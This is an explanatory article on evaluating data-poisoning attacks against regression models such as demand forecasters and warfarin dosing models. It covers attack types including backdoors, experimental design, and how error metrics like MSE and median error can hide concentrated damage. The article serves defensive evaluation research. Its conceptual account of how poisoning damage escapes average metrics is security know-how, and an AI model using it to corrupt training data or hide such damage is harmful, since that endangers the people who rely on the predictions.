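# Measuring the damage that data poisoning does to regression models

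## Poisoning attacks on regression models and the kinds of damage they do

In machine learning, a regression model predicts a number from facts about a case, such as a house's sale price from its floor area and location. Classification models instead choose between categories, such as spam and legitimate mail. Regression models help to set drug doses, price loans, manage power supplies and monitor aircraft engines. Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of the examples from which a model learns, and in regression the damage appears later as wrong predictions. Measuring that damage requires deciding which errors count and how heavily to weigh them.

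Most research on poisoning concerns classification. Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger (2020), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses*, found only one earlier paper on regression, by Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating Machine Learning*. They missed a 2015 study of poisoning by Mei and Zhu that included linear regression. The literature was small then and has grown since, but Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, still describe the subject as neglected.

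### How a regression model is fitted

The simplest regression model is a straight line, which is also the model that most poisoning studies use. Suppose that a town's power company wants to forecast daily demand from the temperature and has records of three days: 52 megawatts at 0 °C, 40 at 10 °C and 34 at 20 °C. No straight line passes through all three points, so the company needs a rule for choosing one.

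The usual rule is least squares. Take any candidate line and, for each recorded day, subtract the actual demand from the demand that the line predicts. The difference is the residual, positive when the prediction is too high and negative when it is too low. Square every residual and average the squares. This average is the mean squared error, or MSE:

MSE = (1/n) × Σ (prediction − correct answer)²

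where n is the number of records. Least squares picks the line with the smallest MSE. For the three days above, that line starts at 51 megawatts at 0 °C and falls by 0.9 megawatts per degree. It predicts 51, 42 and 33, so the residuals are −1, +2 and −1, their squares are 1, 4 and 1, and the MSE is 2. Every other straight line does worse on these records.

The procedure is the same when each case has more facts. The model multiplies each fact by a weight and adds the products and a constant, and least squares chooses the weights and the constant. In the house-price data that Jagielski and colleagues used, each house has 275 numerical features, so the model has 275 weights. Many learning algorithms also penalize large weights, which keeps the model from fitting chance patterns in the data too closely. Ridge regression and LASSO, which recur in the poisoning literature, differ in the form of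 this penalty.

The records used to fit the model make up the training set. A low error on them is weak evidence that the model predicts well, because the procedure chose the line to suit those records. The company therefore keeps other records, the test set, out of the fitting and checks the predictions against them. Jagielski and colleagues used a third of their data for training, a third for testing, and a third, the validation set, for choices made while building the model. In a study of poisoning, the attacker must not be able to alter the test set, because false answers in it can make a damaged model look accurate.

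### What data poisoning is

NIST (2025), the United States standards institute, defines data poisoning as an attack in which an adversary controls a subset of the training data, by inserting or modifying examples. Suppose someone adds one false record to the power company's three, with a demand of 66 megawatts on a day of 20 °C. Least squares on the four records gives a flat line, which predicts 48 megawatts at every temperature. On a test day of 15 °C, the town uses 38 megawatts. The clean model, trained without the false record, predicts 37.5 megawatts, while the poisoned model, trained with it, predicts 48. The damage depends heavily on the amount of poison, because a real training set has thousands of records and one false record would move the line far less.

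NIST distinguishes poisoning from evasion, in which an adversary alters the input to a finished model at prediction time. In the power company's case, evasion would mean tampering with the thermometer. The model itself would be undamaged, so its forecasts would recover once someone repaired the thermometer. A poisoned model gives wrong answers even on unaltered inputs, and continues to do so until someone retrains it on better data. An evaluator therefore measures evasion by changing the test inputs of one model, but measures poisoning by training the model twice, with and without the poisoned data, and usually leaves the test inputs alone.

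Attackers can reach training data in fairly ordinary ways. Jagielski and colleagues point out that many models need regular updates from new data, some of which comes from crowds of participants or from devices outside the owner's control. Müller and colleagues motivate their work with a dataset for dosing the blood thinner warfarin, to which 59 contributors supplied an average of 1.7% of the records each, so a single dishonest contributor could poison about that share.

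### How much of the data is poisoned

The poisoning rate is the share of the training set that the attacker controls. With p poisoned examples and n clean ones, it equals p/(n+p). Some papers instead use the ratio of poisoned to clean examples, p/n, often written α. The two are easy to confuse in prose. If an attacker adds 20 poisoned examples to 100 clean ones, the ratio is 20%, but the poisoning rate is 20/120, or 16.7%.

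| Poisoned examples added per 100 clean | Ratio p/n | Poisoning rate p/(n+p) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4% | 3.8% |
| 10 | 10% | 9.1% |
| 20 | 20% | 16.7% |
| 25 | 25% | 20% |
| 50 | 50% | 33.3% |

The calculation is different when an attacker alters existing records. Altering 20 out of 100 records leaves 80 clean ones, so the poisoning rate is 20% and the ratio of poisoned to clean records is 25%. The model also loses 20 correct examples, which it would keep if the attacker only added records.

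Jagielski and colleagues use both quantities, reporting experiments at poisoning rates from 4% to 20% but stating a theorem about their defence in terms of the ratio α. The theorem caps the MSE on part of the clean data at 1 + α/(1−α) times the clean model's training loss. This multiplier is 1.25 when α is 20%, but a poisoning rate of 20% corresponds to an α of 25%, which gives a multiplier of 1.33. Anyone who uses the 20% from the experiments as α will therefore expect a tighter guarantee than the theorem gives. The paper's definition of the poisoning rate also mistakenly puts the number of clean examples in the numerator, where the formula beside it requires the number of poisoned ones.

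Müller and colleagues' use of ε is similarly puzzling. They describe it as the fraction of poisoned samples in the dataset, but their version of a defence that discards suspicious records keeps 1/(1+ε) of the total, which is correct only if ε is the ratio of poisoned to clean records. With 1,000 records and an ε of 10%, the formula keeps 909 records, but only 900 would be clean if 10% of the dataset were poisoned. At the 2% used in their warfarin experiment, the discrepancy is too small to matter.

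It matters more at high poisoning rates, and researchers disagree about whether such rates are realistic. Jagielski and colleagues observe that earlier work rarely went above 20%, because an attacker can corrupt only a small part of a crowd or of network traffic. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues reply that training data often comes from sensors made by a few suppliers. Devices of the same make have the same weaknesses, so an attacker who can corrupt one can corrupt many more with almost no extra effort. This argument is sensible for industrial data but weaker for data such as hospital records gathered by dozens of separate institutions.

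### Which predictions go wrong, and in which direction

Attackers have different aims, and a measure of damage that suits one aim can miss another. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse et al., 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers, sorts poisoning attacks into indiscriminate, targeted and backdoor attacks. It defines them in terms of misclassified images, but the definitions carry over fairly easily to numerical predictions. The everyday examples that follow are invented.

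An indiscriminate attack worsens predictions in general. For example, a dismissed employee might scramble the power company's records so that its forecasts are useless on cold and warm days alike. Security researchers also call this an availability attack, because legitimate users lose a working service. This damage is hard to hide from anyone who tests the model. Cinà and colleagues note that if a firm outsourced training to a dishonest contractor, a model with generally reduced accuracy would fail the firm's acceptance check.

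A targeted attack, or integrity attack, changes the predictions on chosen inputs and tries to leave the others as they were. For example, a homeowner might corrupt the data behind a property-tax model so that it undervalues his house but still values his neighbours' houses about right. This is harder with a linear model. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues remark that targeted attacks on linear regression also affect points outside the target. This happens because changing a line's slope or intercept changes its predictions almost everywhere. An attacker can more easily confine the damage to a few inputs when the model is more flexible.

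A backdoor attack changes a model's predictions only when a particular signal appears in the input. For example, a car dealer could plant false sales in the records used by a valuation website so that it overprices any car listed with a certain rare option code, then add the code to the cars he wants to sell. According to NIST, backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that need control of both the training data and the data at prediction time, as the dealer's scheme does. In regression, the signal could also be a region of ordinary inputs, such as a narrow band of mileages, and the owner of a car within the band would not need to alter the input. Cinà and colleagues treat backdoors as a separate class, while NIST groups them with targeted attacks as violations of integrity. NIST's grouping is more useful for measurement because the evaluator has to examine the chosen inputs separately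 from the rest for both backdoor and targeted attacks.

Attacks differ in the kind of error the attacker wants, as well as in which inputs they affect. In an error-generic attack, the attacker wants errors of any kind. Someone who corrupts the delivery times in a courier's records to embarrass the firm does not mind whether the resulting estimates are early or late. In an error-specific attack, the attacker wants a particular kind of error, such as overestimation, the example Carnerero-Cano and colleagues give. A generating company that wants to sell more electricity might poison the town's demand forecasts so that they are always too high. That attack is both indiscriminate and error-specific, because it raises every day's forecast. The homeowner's attack is targeted and error-specific, since an overvaluation would cost him money.

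Regression research has concentrated on indiscriminate, error-generic attacks. Jagielski and colleagues test only indiscriminate attacks and leave targeted ones for future work. Eight years later, Carnerero-Cano and colleagues also test indiscriminate, error-generic attacks. The published damage figures therefore measure general loss of accuracy and provide little evidence about what a homeowner or car dealer like those above could achieve.

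### Three jobs for one formula

Poisoning studies use MSE in three roles, which are easy to confuse because the formula hardly changes. The learner uses it as a loss to minimise when fitting the model. The attacker uses it as an objective, choosing poison to maximise it once the learner has refitted the model. The evaluator reports it as a measure of the damage. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues find that most existing attacks on regression aim to maximise MSE, and their own attack does too.

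| Job | Who uses the formula | Data on which it is computed |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | The learner, who minimises it | The training set, poison included |
| Objective | The attacker, who maximises it | Clean data, often a validation set |
| Measure | The evaluator, who reports it | The trusted test set |

The three numbers are not interchangeable, even within one paper. The loss usually includes the penalty on large weights, which does not measure accuracy on the test set. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues also multiply the squared errors in their loss by one half. This does not affect the damage they report, but it would halve any error that a reader calculated from the loss formula by mistake. The damage can also depend heavily on which data the attacker uses to compute the objective. When Jagielski and colleagues switched from the clean training examples to a separate validation set for the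 attacker's objective, the MSE after one attack on house prices, measured the same way, was about seven times as high.

MSE suits all three uses for several reasons. It is smooth, so a small change in the data changes the error by a small amount that can be calculated. This calculation has an exact solution for linear models, which Jagielski and colleagues use, but neural networks need approximations. Evaluators of ordinary regression models already report MSE on a test set, so the results are familiar. When the attacker maximises the same quantity that the evaluator reports, the experiment comes close to a worst case for that quantity, but the search for the most damaging poison is too hard to complete exactly. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues acknowledge that their method may not find the optimum, so a better attacker might do more damage than the reported figure.

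Squared error does not reflect how much a wrong prediction harms people. A demand forecast 10 megawatts too high makes the company waste some fuel, while one 10 megawatts too low may leave part of the town without power, yet each adds 100 to the sum of squared errors. Squaring also makes one miss of 10 count as much as a hundred misses of 1, whether or not the people affected would agree. The units make MSE hard to interpret as well. Jagielski and colleagues scale all answers to run from 0 to 1, and one of their attacks on a model of loan interest rates produced an MSE of 0.0376 at a poisoning rate of 20%. The square root of that small-looking number is 0.19, an error of about a fifth of the whole range of interest rates in the data.

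Jagielski and colleagues translate their MSE results for warfarin into changes of dose. Müller and colleagues report MSE for their general experiments and add the share of acceptable doses for warfarin. Both teams calculate these measures after the attack, so the attacker's objective stays the same. The poison that maximises MSE may not be the poison that puts the most patients in danger, so counting dangerous doses after such an attack may understate the harm a determined attacker could do.

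## Comparing a clean model with a poisoned one

Even a model trained on clean data makes errors, so the evaluator measures an attack's damage as the gap between the clean and poisoned models' errors. That gap depends on how the evaluator splits the data, tunes the models, and calculates the errors and the gap. Published studies differ on all of these.

### The procedure

Before any poison enters the data, the evaluator sets aside a trusted test set that the attacker cannot access. If the evaluator splits the data after poisoning it, the test set will contain false records at about the same rate as the training set. Müller and colleagues give the attacker a quarter of each dataset to make poison from, then use 80% of the remainder for training and 20% for testing. The test set therefore holds 15% of the records, and the attacker sees none of them.

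The evaluator then trains the clean model and adds poison to its training set at several rates. Jagielski and colleagues use five rates, from 4% to 20%, on 1,400 records from each of three datasets. About 467 records from each dataset go into training, so the highest rate adds about 117 false ones. Müller's team uses lower rates, from 0 to 10% in steps of two points, but tests much more widely, on 26 datasets and seven kinds of regression model, three of them nonlinear.

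Carnerero-Cano and colleagues replace clean records with poisoned ones instead of adding to them, so the training set stays the same size while its clean part shrinks. In their smallest dataset, Boston house prices, poisoning at the highest rate, 45%, leaves 139 of the 253 clean training records. Some of the measured damage could come from the missing records. A third model, trained only on the 139 remaining records, would separate the effect of losing clean data from the effect of the poison.

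At each rate the evaluator retrains the model, tunes its settings again and measures both models on the same test cases. The evaluator then repeats the whole experiment with new random splits. Testing on the same cases matters because some splits contain harder cases than others, as in these invented results:

| Split | Clean MSE | Poisoned MSE | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 3.1 | 3.8 | 0.7 |
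| 3 | 2.4 | 2.9 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 4.0 | 4.7 | 0.7 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 0.5 |
| Mean | 2.8 | 3.4 | 0.6 |

Within every split, the poisoned model does worse than the clean one, and by a similar amount. The rises in error have a standard deviation of 0.1, against 0.8 for the clean errors. Comparing the two middle columns without pairing them by split can obscure the poison's effect, since the clean model's error on split 4 is well above the poisoned model's on split 1. The evaluator should report the standard deviation of the rises along with their mean, keeping in mind that it understates the uncertainty about new data because the splits reuse the same records.

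Jagielski and colleagues average over five runs and Carnerero-Cano and colleagues over ten, but Jagielski's tables comparing attacks give only the averages, with no measure of spread. Müller and colleagues apparently use one split per dataset, since their 2,184 runs with defences equal exactly 26 datasets times six poisoning rates, seven models and two defences. Their overall finding covers many datasets, but a reader cannot tell how much the result for any one dataset would change with a different split.

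All three teams split their data at random. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues argue that a split by date would make it hard to distinguish the effect of poison from natural changes in the data. Pairing weakens this objection, because the same changes affect the clean model on the same test days. A split by date is also closer to the real use of a demand forecaster, which always predicts days later than its training records.

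### Why the test data must be trustworthy

Poison makes training error even less reliable than usual, because the model is fitted to the attacker's records too. In the power company example, three genuine records and one false one gave a flat line at 48 megawatts. The MSE of that line is 92 on the three genuine records and 150 on all four. If the attacker adds 56 more false records, each showing exactly 48 megawatts, least squares gives the same line because the new records already lie on it. The forecasts stay as bad as before, but the training MSE falls from 150 to 10.

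Müller and colleagues found a similar divergence in real data. They poisoned the warfarin dataset at 4% and then applied TRIM, a defence that repeatedly fits the model and discards the records it fits worst. Training error fell as TRIM discarded more records, but test error was lowest when TRIM discarded 4% and rose after that, because TRIM had begun to discard genuine patients' records.

A contaminated test set can even make the poisoned model score better than the clean one. Suppose the company tests both models on the genuine day of 15 °C, when the town used 38 megawatts, and on a copy of the attacker's record, which lists 66 megawatts at 20 °C. The clean model has an MSE of 545 and the poisoned model 212, because the false record penalises the clean model for not predicting demand that never occurred. On the genuine day alone, the clean model's squared error is 0.25 and the poisoned model's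 is 100.

Trusted data is easy to get in an experiment, because the researcher adds the poison, but harder to get for a model's owner who suspects a past attack. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2023), in *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning*, argue that owners can often obtain a small clean set by verifying a few of their sources, even if they cannot verify them all. An owner who uses this set to tune the model needs a separate clean set to test it.

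### Tuning the model again

Hyperparameters are settings that the learner chooses before fitting the model, such as the strength of the penalty on large weights. If an evaluator tunes them once, on clean data, and keeps them for every poisoned model, the models can look more fragile than they are. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues found this effect in 2023 when they poisoned image classifiers at rates from 0 to 35% and kept the penalty fixed. The best penalty grew with the amount of poison, since a heavier penalty limits how far a few records can pull the weights. But a penalty heavy enough for a strong attack reduces accuracy when there is no attack, so no single value suits every rate.

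In that study the learner chose the penalty using trusted data. Müller and colleagues instead retune on each of their 156 poisoned training sets, trying a range of settings and keeping those that best predict held-out parts of the set. The held-out parts also contain poison, so the search may select a setting because it predicts the attacker's records. This is still the right design for studying an owner without trusted data, who would have to tune on poisoned data too.

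In their 2026 study of regression, Carnerero-Cano and colleagues found that tuning on clean data gave a penalty close to zero, so they set it to zero at every poisoning rate. By the reasoning in their earlier paper, this may overstate the damage to a model whose owner retunes the penalty. They also scaled the features and answers using the mean and standard deviation of the clean training data, and left attacks on the scaling for future work. An owner who does not know about the poison would calculate the mean and standard deviation from the poisoned data, which could make the damage larger or smaller. With either scaling, the evaluator should convert both models' errors back to the original units before comparing them.

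### Parameters, predictions or errors

An evaluator can compare the two models' parameters, predictions or errors. Comparing parameters takes the least work because it needs no test set. Statisticians have long used a similar method to find influential records, by deleting one record at a time and noting how far each coefficient moves. Comparing parameters makes sense when the coefficient is itself the result, as when an economist estimates how demand responds to price.

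Parameter changes are a poor guide to the damage done to predictions, though. Suppose poison raises the slope of the power company's line by 0.9 megawatts per degree and leaves the intercept unchanged. The forecasts at 0, 10 and 20 °C change by 0, 9 and 18 megawatts, and the mean squared change is 135. If the poison also lowers the intercept by 9 megawatts, the forecasts change by −9, 0 and 9 megawatts, and the mean squared change is 54. The parameters change much more in the second case, but their effects on the forecasts partly cancel. Neural networks are even harder to compare by their parameters, because two networks with quite different weights can make identical predictions.

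Comparing the two models' predictions requires test inputs but no correct answers, which helps when the answers arrive late or never. Jagielski and colleagues report this kind of comparison for warfarin doses. With a LASSO model and a poisoning rate of 20%, the poisoned model's dose differed from the clean model's by at least 139% for half the patients, and by at least 359% for a tenth of them. These figures don't take into account the dose each patient needed. Changes that large can hardly be improvements for most patients, but smaller ones might be.

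Suppose the correct answer is 40, the clean model predicts 30 and the poisoned model predicts 38. The prediction has changed by 8, but the error has shrunk from 10 to 2. Had the poisoned model predicted 22, the prediction would also have changed by 8, but the error would have grown to 18. When Müller and colleagues added 2% poison to the warfarin data, the mean absolute error of Huber regression, a method designed to resist outliers, rose from 8.40 to 8.46. But the number of patients whose predicted dose was within 20% of the correct one also rose, by about 1%. The poison must therefore have moved some predictions closer to the correct dose and others further away.

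### When a change in predictions equals a rise in error

The link between changes and errors is a short piece of algebra. Write e for the clean model's error on a test case, the prediction minus the correct answer, and c for the change in the prediction after poisoning. The poisoned model's error is e + c, so the squared error rises by

(e + c)² − e² = c² + 2ec

In the example above, e is −10 and c is 8, so the squared error changes by 64 − 160 = −96. If c were −8, it would change by 64 + 160 = 224. Because c² is never negative, any improvement has to come from 2ec, which is negative when the change in the prediction has the opposite sign to the clean model's error.

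For a linear model, the evaluator can calculate the average of c² directly from the parameters. List the features of a case in a column vector x, with a 1 at the top to stand for the constant, and let d be the vector of parameter changes, poisoned minus clean. The prediction changes by c = d′x, which means multiplying each parameter change by its feature and adding the results. Averaging over the test cases gives

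mean of c² = mean of (d′x)(x′d) = d′Md, where M = mean of xx′

M is the second-moment matrix of the features, and its entries are the average products of each pair of features. It accounts for the cancelling that the parameters alone conceal. In the power company's case, one false record moved the intercept from 51 to 48 and the slope from −0.9 to 0, so d is (−3, 0.9). Over the three recorded days, the average of the temperatures is 10 and the average of their squares is 166.7. This gives

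d′Md = (−3)² × 1 + 2 × (−3) × 0.9 × 10 + 0.9² × 166.7 = 9 − 54 + 135 = 90

The MSE on those days rose from 2 to 92, which is also a rise of 90. The match is exact because the average of 2ec is zero. Over any set of cases, the full rise in MSE is

rise in MSE = d′Md + 2d′g, where g = mean of ex

The two quantities are equal whenever d′g is zero, and g is zero when the clean model's errors have no linear relationship with the features. Least squares guarantees this on the clean model's training data, since any remaining relationship would allow a better line. On new cases it holds only approximately, and only if the clean model is close to the best linear model for them. On the 15 °C test day, for example, the forecast changed by 10.5 megawatts, so c² is 110.25, but the squared error rose by 99.75.

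Jagielski and colleagues prove a related result for least squares without a penalty. An attacker who maximises the MSE on the clean training data chooses the same poison as one who maximises the change in predictions on that data, because the two objectives differ only by the clean model's MSE, which the attacker cannot affect. Their proof replaces the correct answers with the clean model's predictions and shows that the learner still produces the same poisoned model. This step fails for ridge regression, contrary to the paper's claim, because the ridge penalty shrinks the weights and refitting the model to its own predictions shrinks them again. With any such penalty, the clean model's errors stay related to the features even on its own training data. Poison that pushes the weights back up can then reduce the error, so d′Md still measures the change in a linear model's predictions but no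 longer measures the damage.

### Difference or ratio

An evaluator can compare the errors of the clean and poisoned models by subtracting them or dividing them. Jagielski and colleagues define an attack's success as the difference in test MSE, but they give most prominence to a ratio. Their attacks raised the MSE to at most 155.7 times that of the clean model. They do not state which dataset or model produced this figure.

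The ratio equals 1 plus the rise in error divided by the clean error, so it grows as the clean error shrinks, even if the poisoned model gets no worse. The highest poisoned MSE in the paper's tables is 0.369, for a LASSO model of house prices. If the 155.7 came from that model, its clean MSE was about 0.0024. If the clean MSE had been twice as high, the same poisoned MSE would have been a 78-fold rise. Squaring the errors also enlarges the ratio. The same attack raised the RMSE, the square root of the MSE, from roughly 5% of the range of house prices to 61%, which still ruins the model but is only about a 12.5-fold rise.

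The loan data show the opposite situation. Jagielski and colleagues observe that a straight-line model already fitted these data poorly, so the clean MSE was high before any attack and the ratios were smaller. The ratios were smaller partly because the rise in MSE is divided by a larger number, but the attacks also did less damage in absolute terms. The highest poisoned MSE listed for LASSO on the loan data is 0.0376, about a tenth of the figure for house prices, and the rise from the clean MSE must be smaller than that. They suggest that when clean data lie close to a line, an attacker can place poison further away from them and so pull the model harder. Someone who saw only the ratios could not tell how much of the difference came from the larger divisor and how much from real resistance to the attack.

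A difference in error is easier to connect to harm because it does not depend on how good the model used to be. A ratio allows comparison between tasks in different units, but it becomes unstable when the clean error is close to zero. Reporting both models' errors lets the reader calculate either. Percentage increases also need careful wording. Müller and colleagues write in their abstract that 2% poison increased the MSE *to* 150%, a ratio of 1.5, whereas an increase *by* 150% would be a ratio of 2.5.

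### Averaging over many datasets

Studies with many datasets usually condense them into one average. Müller and colleagues scale the answers in all 26 datasets to run from 0 to 1 and average the MSE across them. Most of their models have an average MSE of about 0.003 without poison, and 4% poison roughly doubles it. An average like this can conceal very different results, as three invented datasets show:

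| Dataset | Clean MSE | Poisoned MSE | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.001 | 0.010 | 10 |
| B | 0.001 | 0.001 | 1 |
| C | 0.030 | 0.033 | 1.1 |
| Average | 0.0107 | 0.0147 | 4.0 |

Dividing the average poisoned MSE by the average clean MSE gives a rise of 38%. Averaging the three ratios of poisoned to clean MSE gives a fourfold rise, and the median ratio is 1.1. All three summaries are correct, but none shows that the attack greatly increased one model's error and left another's unchanged. The average MSEs depend mostly on dataset C because its model already had a high error before poisoning.

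Scaling the answers to between 0 and 1 creates another problem, because the range depends on the two most extreme answers in the data. Suppose house prices run from $50,000 to $1 million. An error of $50,000 is then about 5% of the range. If the data also include one mansion at $10 million, the same error is 0.5% of the range and its scaled square is about 110 times smaller, although a buyer who overpays by $50,000 loses just as much. Equal scaled errors in two datasets can therefore represent very unequal harm, even apart from the question of whether a mistaken house price matters as much as a mistaken dose.

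Averaging over models loses information in the same way. In the warfarin experiment, the median ratio of poisoned to clean mean absolute error across the seven models was 1.29, but individual ratios ranged from 1.01 for Huber regression to 1.32 for LASSO. Müller and colleagues report each model's result alongside the median and break down their 26-dataset averages in a supplement. A hospital that has already chosen one model needs the result for that model rather than the median.

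## Average error measures and how large errors move them

A hospital that has chosen a model must still decide how to average the model's errors across patients. An attacker can make every prediction slightly worse or a few predictions much worse, and the common averages respond very differently to these two patterns.

### The measures and their formulas

Write y for the correct answer to a test case and e for the model's error on it, the prediction minus y. The size of the error, ignoring its sign, is |e|, and n is the number of test cases. Four measures need only the errors:

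MSE = (1/n) × Σ e²

RMSE = √MSE

MAE = (1/n) × Σ |e|

median absolute error = the middle value of |e| when the cases stand in order of size

Root mean squared error (RMSE) and mean absolute error (MAE) are in the units of the answers, such as milligrams, whereas mean squared error (MSE) is in squared units. MSE and RMSE rank models identically on a test set because taking the square root preserves their order. *Learning to predict test effectiveness* (2022), a study of software testing, reports all three.

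The mean absolute percentage error, or MAPE, divides each error by the correct answer before averaging:

MAPE = (100/n) × Σ |e|/|y|

In the warfarin data that Jagielski and colleagues used, the clean model's weekly doses ran from 15.5 mg at the tenth percentile to 52.5 mg at the ninetieth. If those doses are correct, an error of 5 mg is 32% of the lower dose and under 10% of the higher. These percentages probably reflect the medical importance of the mistake better than the raw 5 mg does. But MAPE is undefined when a correct answer is zero, so *Analysis of Empirical Mode Decomposition-based Load and Renewable Time Series Forecasting* (2020) uses it for electricity demand but not for wind power, which can fall to zero. Correct answers close to zero are nearly as much of a problem, since an error of 1 megawatt on a true output of 0.01 megawatts counts as 10,000%. Where demand stays well above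 zero, MAPE and RMSE can rise by similar factors. One forecasting method's MAPE was 5.5 times as high in the worst of that study's three demand scenarios as in the best, and its RMSE was 5.6 times as high.

MAPE also penalises an overestimate more than an underestimate by the same factor. Predicting double the correct dose is an error of 100%, while predicting half of it is an error of 50%. An underestimate cannot have an error above 100% unless the prediction is negative, but the error of an overestimate has no limit. An attack that pushes warfarin doses towards zero can therefore produce a lower MAPE than one that triples them, even though too little warfarin leads to clots and too much leads to bleeding.

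R², the coefficient of determination, compares the model with the crude alternative of predicting the average answer, ȳ, every time:

R² = 1 − Σ e² / Σ (y − ȳ)² = 1 − MSE / variance of the answers

A perfect model has an R² of 1. As *Ageing Analysis of Embedded SRAM on a Large-Scale Testbed Using Machine Learning* (2023) explains, a score of 0 means that the model is no better than always predicting the average, and a negative score means that it is worse. On the power company's three genuine days, demand averaged 42 megawatts with a variance of 56. The clean line's MSE of 2 gives an R² of 0.96. The poisoned line's MSE of 92 gives −0.64, so the company would have done better to ignore the temperature and predict 42 megawatts every day.

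R² depends on how much the true values vary, so it can change even when the errors stay the same. A demand model with an MSE of 25 has an R² of 0.94 over a year in which demand has a standard deviation of 20 megawatts. Over a mild month with a standard deviation of 5, the same MSE gives an R² of 0.

Normalised MSE also divides the MSE by a number calculated from the answers, but researchers differ on which number. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues divide by the mean of the squared answers:

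normalised MSE = Σ e² / Σ y²

This looks almost the same as the fraction in R² but can give a very different impression of a model.

MSE is the most common measure in poisoning studies. Jagielski and colleagues used it in 2018, and so did Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *With Great Dispersion Comes Greater Resilience*, on data about house prices, loans, health care and bike sharing. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues reported normalised MSE in 2026. Müller and colleagues used MSE in their comparison of 26 datasets but switched to MAE for warfarin, where an error in dose units means more to a doctor. Power forecasters tend to use different measures. *Internet of Predictable Things (IoPT) Framework to Increase Cyber-Physical System Resiliency* (2021) describes an experiment that poisoned an electricity demand forecaster by adding random noise to its training records, and measured the result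 with RMSE and MAPE. The MAPE formula printed there divides by the correct answer outside the sum, so it is unclear which answer to use.

### One growing error

Suppose that one prediction gets steadily worse while the other n − 1 stay as they are. Let t be the size of the growing error, S the sum of the other squared errors and A the sum of the other absolute errors. Then

MSE = (S + t²)/n

MAE = (A + t)/n

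When one of n absolute errors, t, grows by one unit and the others stay fixed, the MAE rises by 1/n, whatever the size of t. The MSE rises by (2t + 1)/n, so each further unit adds more than the last. The median absolute error does not change once t is above the middle of the list, because the median depends only on which errors lie above and below it.

The table below starts from 100 errors of 2 and lets one of them grow.

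| Size of the growing error | MSE | RMSE | MAE | Median absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 20 | 7.96 | 2.82 | 2.18 | 2 |
| 200 | 403.96 | 20.10 | 3.98 | 2 |
| 2,000 | 40,003.96 | 200.01 | 21.98 | 2 |

Once one error t dominates, S hardly matters and the RMSE is close to t/√n, so in the bottom rows of the table a tenfold larger error gives a tenfold larger RMSE. The RMSE then grows linearly with t, as the MAE does, but √n times as steeply, which is ten times as steeply with 100 cases. EUMeTrain's *Mean Absolute Error (MAE) and Root Mean Squared Error (RMSE)*, a teaching page for weather forecasters, describes the MAE as a linear score and the RMSE as a quadratic one. "Quadratic" accurately describes how the RMSE weighs errors against one another before taking the root, but not how the RMSE grows in those bottom rows.

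Normalised MSE and 1 − R² are the MSE divided by a fixed number, so they also grow with the square of the error. MAPE grows linearly with the error, with slope 100/(n|y|), so an error of a given size raises it more when the correct value y is closer to zero.

### Breakdown points

Statisticians describe this kind of sensitivity with the breakdown point, the smallest share of the data that, if corrupted, can move a statistic arbitrarily far. One large enough error out of n can raise a mean to any height, and the share 1/n shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the breakdown point of a mean is 0. MSE, MAE and MAPE are all means, and RMSE is the square root of one, so all four have a breakdown point of 0. As an error gets larger, the MAE rises more slowly than the MSE, but it still has no upper limit.

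The median has a breakdown point of 50%. With 100 errors, it is the midpoint of the 50th and 51st in order of size. If 49 errors become enormous, the 50th and 51st are still untouched errors, so the median stays within the range of the untouched errors. If 50 become enormous, the 51st is one of them, and the median can grow without limit.

A high breakdown point is useful when the extreme values are mistakes in the data, such as a mistyped reading, but it can be a serious fault in a measure of damage. An attack could ruin 49 of every 100 predictions without changing the median absolute error.

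### A hundred cases, three attacks

In an invented example, a trusted test set has 100 cases, and any error larger than 10 units is unsafe. The clean model is wrong by 2 units on every case. Attack A raises every error to 5 units. Attack B raises four errors to 23 units and leaves the other 96 at 2. Attack C raises the same four to 46 units and also leaves the rest at 2.

| | Clean model | Attack A | Attack B | Attack C |
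|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors | 100 of 2 | 100 of 5 | 96 of 2, four of 23 | 96 of 2, four of 46 |
| MSE | 4 | 25 | 25 | 88.48 |
| RMSE | 2 | 5 | 5 | 9.41 |
| MAE | 2 | 5 | 2.84 | 3.76 |
| Median absolute error | 2 | 5 | 2 | 2 |

For attack B, the MSE is (96 × 4 + 4 × 529)/100 = 25, and the MAE is (96 × 2 + 4 × 23)/100 = 2.84.

Attacks A and B have the same MSE, but A leaves every case within the safe limit while B puts four cases at more than twice the limit. An attacker who wanted only to maximise MSE would have no reason to prefer one to the other, but a patient would have reason to prefer A.

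The MAE makes the comparison worse, because it is higher for attack A than for attack C, whose four errors are each more than four times the safe limit. Those four errors would have to reach 77 units for attack C's MAE to match attack A's. The median absolute error is worse still, because it is the same for attacks B and C as for the clean model.

The same doubt applies to real results. Müller and colleagues tested an earlier attack, StatP, on a neural network at a poisoning rate of 10% and found that the MSE barely moved, from 0.051 to 0.055 on answers scaled to run from 0 to 1. They concluded that the attack does not work on such models. That is correct on average, but a rise of 0.004 would also result if 99% of the predictions stayed the same and 1% went from a typical error of 0.23 to an error of 0.67, two-thirds of the whole range. There is no evidence that this happened, but Müller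 and colleagues' own explanation makes it reasonable to check. They argue that the false records sit in extreme corners of the data where genuine cases rarely occur, and that a flexible model can fit them and the genuine data at once. Such a model would be badly wrong for the occasional genuine case in a corner, and the average error would hardly change.

The comparison of B with C shows a different weakness of squared error. Suppose the cases are patients and an overdose of 23 units is already fatal. Attack C then kills no more people than attack B, yet its MSE is 3.5 times as high. This can mislead someone choosing between defences. Take two defences against attack C, one that halves the four large errors to 23 and another that fully restores two of the four patients to an error of 2:

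| Result after attack C | MSE | MAE | Patients past the safe limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 88.48 | 3.76 | 4 |
| Four errors halved to 23 | 25 | 2.84 | 4 |
| Two patients restored | 46.24 | 2.88 | 2 |

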